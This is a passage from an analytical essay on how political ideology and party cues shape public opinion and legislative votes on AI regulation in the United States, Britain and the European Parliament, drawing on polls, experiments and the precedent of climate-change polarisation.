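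*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) put overall concern at 52% in June 2026. By then other pollsters were finding Democrats more worried than Republicans. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative effect on the country. In the summer the figures were 41% and 36%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The questions differ too much to show how fast the gap grew.

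Each party may worry more about AI while the other holds the White House, which would fit Republicans under Biden and Democrats under Trump. But Democrats' concern also rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under Biden. The release of ChatGPT during that period is a more likely cause of that rise.

Neither form of essentialism explains the reversal well. Dislike of change would have kept Republicans more worried than Democrats, and trust in markets would have made them less worried from the start. The link between party and worry about AI reversed within about five years, so it is an accident by the definition given at the beginning.

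The link between party and support for regulation has been steadier. In votes and surveys from Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second, Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to favour regulation, as the weaker free-market argument predicts. The size of the gap has varied a lot, though. In an earlier Navigator Research survey, taken when few people ranked AI as a priority, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation. By October 2026 the gap had grown from four points to 13, almost entirely because Democratic support had risen.

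Another lasting difference between the parties may be over rivalry with other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Republicans have long put more weight on military strength, so they may be applying an old conviction to AI. They may also be taking a cue from Trump, who has told them that the country is in a race for "global dominance". The gap by age was wider than the gap by party, with 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30 giving one of those answers.

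### Trust follows the presidency

People can want the government to regulate AI without expecting it to do the job well. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about confidence in government and companies, and compared the answers with Pew's from 2024. The table shows both sets of answers beside the trend in concern. A minus sign means Republicans gave the answer more often.

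| Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap, Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | −13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024: Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% | −16 to +13 |
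| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024: Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | 2026: Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% | −1 to +12 |

The largest swing, 29 points, is in confidence in the government, and the presidency changed parties between the two surveys. Republicans and Democrats have long trusted the federal government more when their own party runs it, so the swing would be unsurprising even if AI policy had stayed the same.

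The timing supports that reading. Anderson and Bishop report that by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This was before Congress considered the ban on state AI laws and nine months before Trump's order against those laws. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than the United States. Still, Trump had cancelled Biden's main order on AI on his first day, so some Democrats may have been judging that decision as well as the president.

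Distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats but fell by only nine among Republicans, most of whom still doubted that a Republican administration could regulate AI well. National distrust rose from 62% to 67%, so the parties had not simply swapped positions.

If the presidency is the main cause, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat next wins. This would affect support for any law that gives officials wide discretion. A Democrat whose views on AI stayed the same might support giving the government power to block training runs in 2024, oppose it in 2026, and support it again in 2029 if a Democrat won the 2028 election.

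### Opinions of companies and parties

Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The head of the Harris Poll, which ran the survey, said that large technology companies had been "more left, more progressive" for a decade and that AI companies had now shifted to the right.

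Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point. It had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans had warmed to OpenAI because they like business or technology, they should also have warmed to Anthropic, which sells much the same thing. It seems more likely that they were judging companies by their relations with Trump. Another possible explanation is that fewer people have an opinion of Anthropic. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of Americans used its chatbot, Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT.

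Age can't explain much of the link between party and AI views, although Axios suggests it contributes because young people lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. In the Harris survey, 42% of the youngest adults expected AI to harm the jobs and wages of people like them, compared with 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers.

Enthusiasm for AI among Republicans also seems to rise with loyalty to Trump. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identified with MAGA viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The four-point difference between MAGA Republicans and Republicans overall is too small to prove anything by itself.

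Voters have not decided which party handles AI better. The same Fox News poll put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. Navigator found that 25% trusted Republicans more and 23% trusted Democrats more, while a majority trusted neither or were unsure. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll with Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, also within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats "a significant advantage".

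The polls disagree partly because their questions differed. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, including people who would probably have told Navigator that they didn't know. Trump's attack on "doomers" in mid-September may have helped Democrats in the Rasmussen poll, but one poll before the attack and one after are poor evidence of its effect.

In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on every issue except AI, including by seven points on the economy and ten on the deficit. Most Americans want AI slowed or regulated more, so Democrats should have led comfortably on AI too if those Americans had thought of them as the party of safety. Rothschild says they didn't because both parties keep changing their positions and Democrats are "all over the map".

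### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump is the most important source of party cues for Republicans, and his cues on AI have been inconsistent. In May 2026 White House officials said he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before its release. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His tone had changed more than his policy, and a Republican who wanted to follow him would have found it hard to predict what he would support.

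*Trump and AI*, an unsigned online poll of 1,007 likely voters, was conducted on the two days after the "hoax" remark. Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%, compared with 80% to 10% among Democrats. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know.

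Most Republicans, then, had either missed the cue or read it the other way. Two days is also very little time for views to change, and the lower Republican figure on pace in AP-NORC's poll later that month may partly reflect a delayed response to the cue.

Similar evidence from May suggests that Republicans might follow Trump towards regulation. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the testing plan to 750 Republican voters and said that Trump was considering it. Of these voters, 47% strongly supported the plan and another 30% somewhat supported it. Support was high, but every respondent heard Trump's name, so the poll can't show how much difference the name made.

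In a 2017 experiment on issues other than AI, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and told a third group nothing about his position. Many Republicans moved toward the position they were told Trump held. Those who knew little about politics or approved of Trump were among the most likely to do so. This is good evidence for the social theory, and it suggests that Republican opinion on AI could move either way if Trump took a clear position and kept to it.

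Republican opposition to data centres grew despite Trump's support for them, so his influence has limits when people can see the effects for themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* cites a July poll in which hostility had grown faster among Democrats, so Trump may have slowed the change among his own voters.

Politicians also follow voters. Trump's remark about guardrails came within days of the midterm elections, after months of polls in which most Republicans wanted caution. If Republican support for regulation rises this winter, it will be hard to tell how much he caused and how much he anticipated. In June, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* quoted one of the network's pollsters as saying that attitudes to regulating AI "remain fluid".

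### The precedent of climate change

Today's small partisan gaps on AI could widen, as they did on climate change. In 1988 George H.W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Ten years later, Gallup found that just under half of each party said the effects of global warming had begun. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright followed the question over the next decade, and by 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said yes, compared with only about two-fifths of Republicans.

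In between, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had called for expensive cuts in emissions, and Al Gore, a Democrat, had taken up the cause. Conservative think tanks, some of which received money from oil companies, published doubts about the science. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that it carried more messages on climate from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters became more sceptical in response to the Democratic messages. Voters can evidently reject a position because the other party's leaders support it. On AI, support for safety rules from Sanders or a Democratic Congress could turn Republicans against those rules in the same way, even if Trump said nothing.

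The climate case also counts against garrison's argument that party cues matter less once an issue is familiar. Americans had heard far more about global warming by 2008 than in the 1990s, yet Republicans and Democrats disagreed about it more, and the gap was widest among educated people. Essentialists can reply that climate policy always meant taxes and regulation, which the right was bound to oppose once the proposals became serious. That would explain opposition to Kyoto, but not why so many Republicans came to doubt the temperature record.

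AI differs from climate change in several ways that should make the same split less likely. Coal and oil companies mostly opposed limits on emissions, and they employed many people in Republican states. AI companies disagree with one another, some of them ask for regulation, and they give money to candidates of both parties. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol, whereas most voters would not notice the cost of a limit on training runs. People in Republican towns already blame AI for their electricity bills, while the worst effects of climate change seemed far away in 1997.

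However, the danger from AI may be easier for politicians to deny than climate change was. Climate scientists largely agreed about the cause of warming, so a politician who denied it had to reject the view of nearly the whole profession. AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and a party leader who wants to call it a hoax can cite eminent researchers who say something close to that. The partisan gap over climate also took about a decade to open, and ChatGPT is only four years old, so a similar gap over AI could still develop.

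## Evidence from Britain and the European Union

It is hard to separate Americans' views of AI from their views of Trump. He does not lead a party in Britain or Germany, so his influence would be less likely to explain a left–right divide over AI there, although Britons and Germans have opinions of him too. European researchers have also measured people's economic left–right views directly, whereas most American pollsters only ask which party people support.

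### Eight uses of AI in Britain

The fullest European evidence comes from the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of a panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) recruits at random. The interviews took place in October and November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, a few months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government.

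Panel members answer two standard sets of political questions. The economic set covers topics such as whether government should redistribute income and whether big business benefits owners at workers' expense. The libertarian–authoritarian set covers topics such as stiffer sentences and teaching children to obey authority. "Libertarian" here means socially permissive, so a British libertarian can be a socialist. Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each, and did the same for libertarians and authoritarians.

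People rated eight uses of AI on two four-point scales, one for how beneficial each use seemed and one for how much it concerned them. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3. If the points are numbered 0 to 3, someone who thinks AI cancer scans are very beneficial (3) and is not very concerned about them (1) scores +2. The table shows the average scores.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Gap | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Gap |
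|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition by police | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| Judging whether people will repay loans | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Detecting cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
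| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

People on the right were more positive than people on the left about every technology except driverless cars. The two sides saw similar benefits, but the left worried more. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, while 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. People on the left were also more likely to fear that facial recognition would lead to false accusations (63% against 45%) and that robotic carers would cost jobs (62% against 44%).

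The left and right differed most over uses of AI that affect who gets welfare, whom the police identify as a suspect and who gets a loan. They disagreed about welfare and policing long before AI, and Jacobson and colleagues found that American legislators, too, divide over AI when it revives an older dispute. The left and right were only 0.1 points apart, on a scale spanning six points, over large language models, which are closer to what accelerationists want to speed up and the safety-focused camp fears.

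Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on facial recognition and automated welfare decisions, while libertarians were more favourable to driverless cars and robotic carers. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians may like these products because they widen people's choices. Alternatively, authoritarians may dislike unfamiliar machines, as the American conservatives in Castelo and Ward's research seemed to. The British scales separate economic from social conservatism, and only social conservatism is associated with wariness of driverless cars.

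These averages could mislead if, say, right-wing people were also richer. Sippy and colleagues therefore ran regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same, using both political scales, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education. Right-wing views still went with higher scores for every use except driverless cars, but the effects were fairly small. For facial recognition, each point towards the authoritarian end went with a score 0.52 higher, compared with 0.18 for each point to the right. Some of the right's enthusiasm for facial recognition therefore seems to come from its views on law and order. All the characteristics together explained 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition, 4% for language models and 1% for chatbots.

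### What would make people comfortable

The right liked AI more than the left did, but was almost as likely to want laws governing it. Given a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left and 70% of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest. Approval by a government regulator was chosen by 58% of the left and 55% of the right. The formula used earlier for American voters gives correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. These are at or below the bottom of the American range, even though the study left out the middle third, which should make the difference between left and right look larger.

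Sippy and colleagues had expected a stronger link. Most people on the right said that laws would reassure them, even though Labour, which they were likely to distrust, was in government at the time. The libertarian–authoritarian gap was slightly wider, with 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians choosing laws. Authoritarians, who value order and obedience, may have been less interested because they think of AI laws as protecting individuals from the police and other authorities.

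In the regressions, people with more right-wing views were still slightly less likely to choose either laws or a regulator, but Sippy and colleagues conclude that income and digital skills mattered more. A household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, raised the odds of choosing laws by 68%, while each point to the right on a scale from one to five lowered them by 11%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of politics, because moving from the left end of the scale to the right end would lower the odds by about 38%, nearly as much as having a low income does. However, few people are at either end.

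Poorer people in Britain were more concerned about every use of AI, but less likely to say that laws would make them comfortable with it. They may expect less from government. In Britain, as in America, people who worry about AI evidently don't always have faith in regulation.

The question about comfort is an imperfect test of support for regulation. People who already like AI need less reassurance, which alone might explain why the right chose laws slightly less often. The survey's questions also covered uses of AI but not its pace or the risk of catastrophe, which is a more serious limitation for the mapping. A person can want AI to read cancer scans and also want governments to ban superintelligence. The study is good evidence that economic views have little to do with wanting rules for AI in Britain, but it doesn't show whether the British right wants AI developed faster.

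### Voters in Germany, Japan and the United States

Before ChatGPT's release, König, Wurster and Siewert surveyed 1,025 Germans about rules to make AI assistants more transparent and less wasteful of energy for *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (2023). Supporters of free markets were less keen than others on "hard" measures, such as legal standards and bans, but no less keen on "soft" ones, such as labels and information. The modest version of the free-market argument predicts a weak link of this kind. König and colleagues concluded from its weakness that the issue was not yet politicised.

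Concern for future generations predicted support for both kinds of measure far better than economic views did. People on the left or the right can have that concern, but the questions used to measure it came from a scale of environmental concern, and German environmentalists lean left. When König and colleagues left environmental concern out of their analysis, market views mattered more. Their main result may therefore understate the role of ideology, because they treat environmentalism as separate from ideology.

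In *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*, Hemesath and Tepe (2024) ran the same experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, with between 1,100 and 1,200 people in each country. Participants compared hypothetical sets of rules for self-driving cars that differed in six ways, including who was liable for accidents, how strict the safety standards were and whether a human had to supervise. In all three countries, people preferred stricter safety rules and more legal responsibility for manufacturers, and their political beliefs made hardly any difference.

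Even the Americans in the experiment did not divide much along political lines. But driverless cars were the only use of AI on which the British left and right had identical scores, so agreement about them may be unusually easy. An experiment about welfare decisions could well have found a wider divide.

### Conservatives, Labour and safety

British governments have not followed the mapping. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and his government set up an institute to test advanced models. He also said he would not rush to regulate. He took the danger seriously but did not want many new rules, and that combination does not fit the mapping.

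Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but once in office it put growth first, and the promised bill did not appear. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan to improve public services and the economy. The Tony Blair Institute, which approves of faster adoption, describes the plan in *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025) and found a gap between this agenda and public attitudes. A month after the plan, Labour renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

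Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has talked much more about safety. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham used his first conference speech as Labour leader to promise a "new global code" for AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no need for a law against superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a leading language model there.

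Breese quotes a lawyer who thought this was overstated. Developers who train on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the worst they usually face is a lawsuit from the owners. Narayan, a Labour minister, agrees with Sacks, an ally of Trump, that existing law is enough.

Members of Parliament who want to ban superintelligence also come from both left and right. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) describes a September letter asking Burnham to support a bill by the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. The signers included John McDonnell from Labour's left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Arlene Foster, a unionist who once led Northern Ireland's government. Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists also signed. Only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed,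 so the letter shows that the ban has supporters in several parties, but not that it is popular in any of them.

The government rejected Sobel's bill but later moved some way towards regulation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. By 4 December, Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

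Labour thus shifted its emphasis from growth to safety in under two years, while staying in office and in roughly the same place on the economic scale. A new leader partly explains the change. Breese also points to growing pressure for a law that autumn, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and AI agents attacked government systems in several countries.

### Party groups and the AI Act

The European Parliament is better than Westminster for comparing left and right, because its members sit in ideological groups and it publishes each member's votes. From left to right, the main groups are The Left, the Greens, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe, the centre-right European People's Party, and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). Two nationalist groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, have sat furthest to the right since 2024. Many of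 the Patriots' members came from an earlier group, Identity and Democracy.

In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The vote was 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Among members who took part, excluding Renew and those without a group, 86% on both the left and the right voted for the Act.

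The Left was the only group that mostly voted against the Act. Critics on the left had complained that it gave the police too much room for biometric surveillance, so they were probably not voting for faster AI. On the right, Giorgia Meloni's Italian government was eager to take credit for the Act. ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) quotes one of the government's undersecretaries praising Italy's success in getting "certain, slender rules" instead of self-regulation. But Brando Benifei, the centre-left Italian who helped to steer the Act through Parliament, said Meloni's government had been "very absent" from the negotiations.

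A final vote can be nearly unanimous despite earlier disagreements, because the main groups and the national governments have usually agreed on a compromise by then. Two votes in 2026 were more divided. The table shows the share of each group that voted in favour and, where most members did not, the most common other choice.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | AI convention, March 2026 | Delay to the AI Act, June 2026 |
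|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14% (72% against) | 98% | 20% (76% against) |
| Greens | 91% | 100% | 76% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Renew Europe | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| European People's Party | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| ECR | 64% | 4% (82% abstained) | 17% (83% abstained) |
| Identity and Democracy, then Patriots | 77% | 0% (89% against) | 26% (66% abstained) |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | not yet founded | 0% (100% against) | 0% (100% abstained) |

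The Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, drew up a treaty on AI and human rights. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that all 164 voting members of the centre-right People's Party supported it, but only three of the 165 in the groups to its right did. The vote therefore divided the centre-right from the nationalist right. Many nationalist parties distrust international bodies, much as American Republicans prefer to regulate AI without coordinating with other countries, so the vote may have been more about sovereignty than AI.

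The June vote postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses and added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 423 votes for the package, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Counted as before, 73% of the left and 58% of the right voted for it. The left's higher support does not show that it was keener to loosen the rules, because the package also included the ban.

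In the debate, however, the ECR abstained because it thought the package did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Renew and both nationalist groups also wanted the package to go further. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the ban on the apps. Abstaining allowed the right to object without defeating the package. Its defeat would have kept the original August 2026 deadline for many high-risk systems.

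European parties divide over loosening the AI Act roughly as the mapping predicts, with the right asking for fewer rules and the left defending the existing ones. But the centre-left mostly voted for the delay, as did three-quarters of the Greens despite their complaints. The postponed rules cover matters such as hiring and credit, so the vote is weak evidence of how fast anyone wants the most powerful models to advance.

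It is also unclear how much the nationalists have changed their minds since 2024, when most of Identity and Democracy supported the Act. The 2024 election changed the Parliament's members, and its nationalist parties regrouped afterwards. A party can also vote for a law and later want it simplified, as the People's Party did.

Nationality sometimes mattered more than ideology. Only seven of the 73 French members who took part in the June vote supported the delay, compared with 66 of 90 Germans. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, although most of their colleagues from other countries voted in favour.
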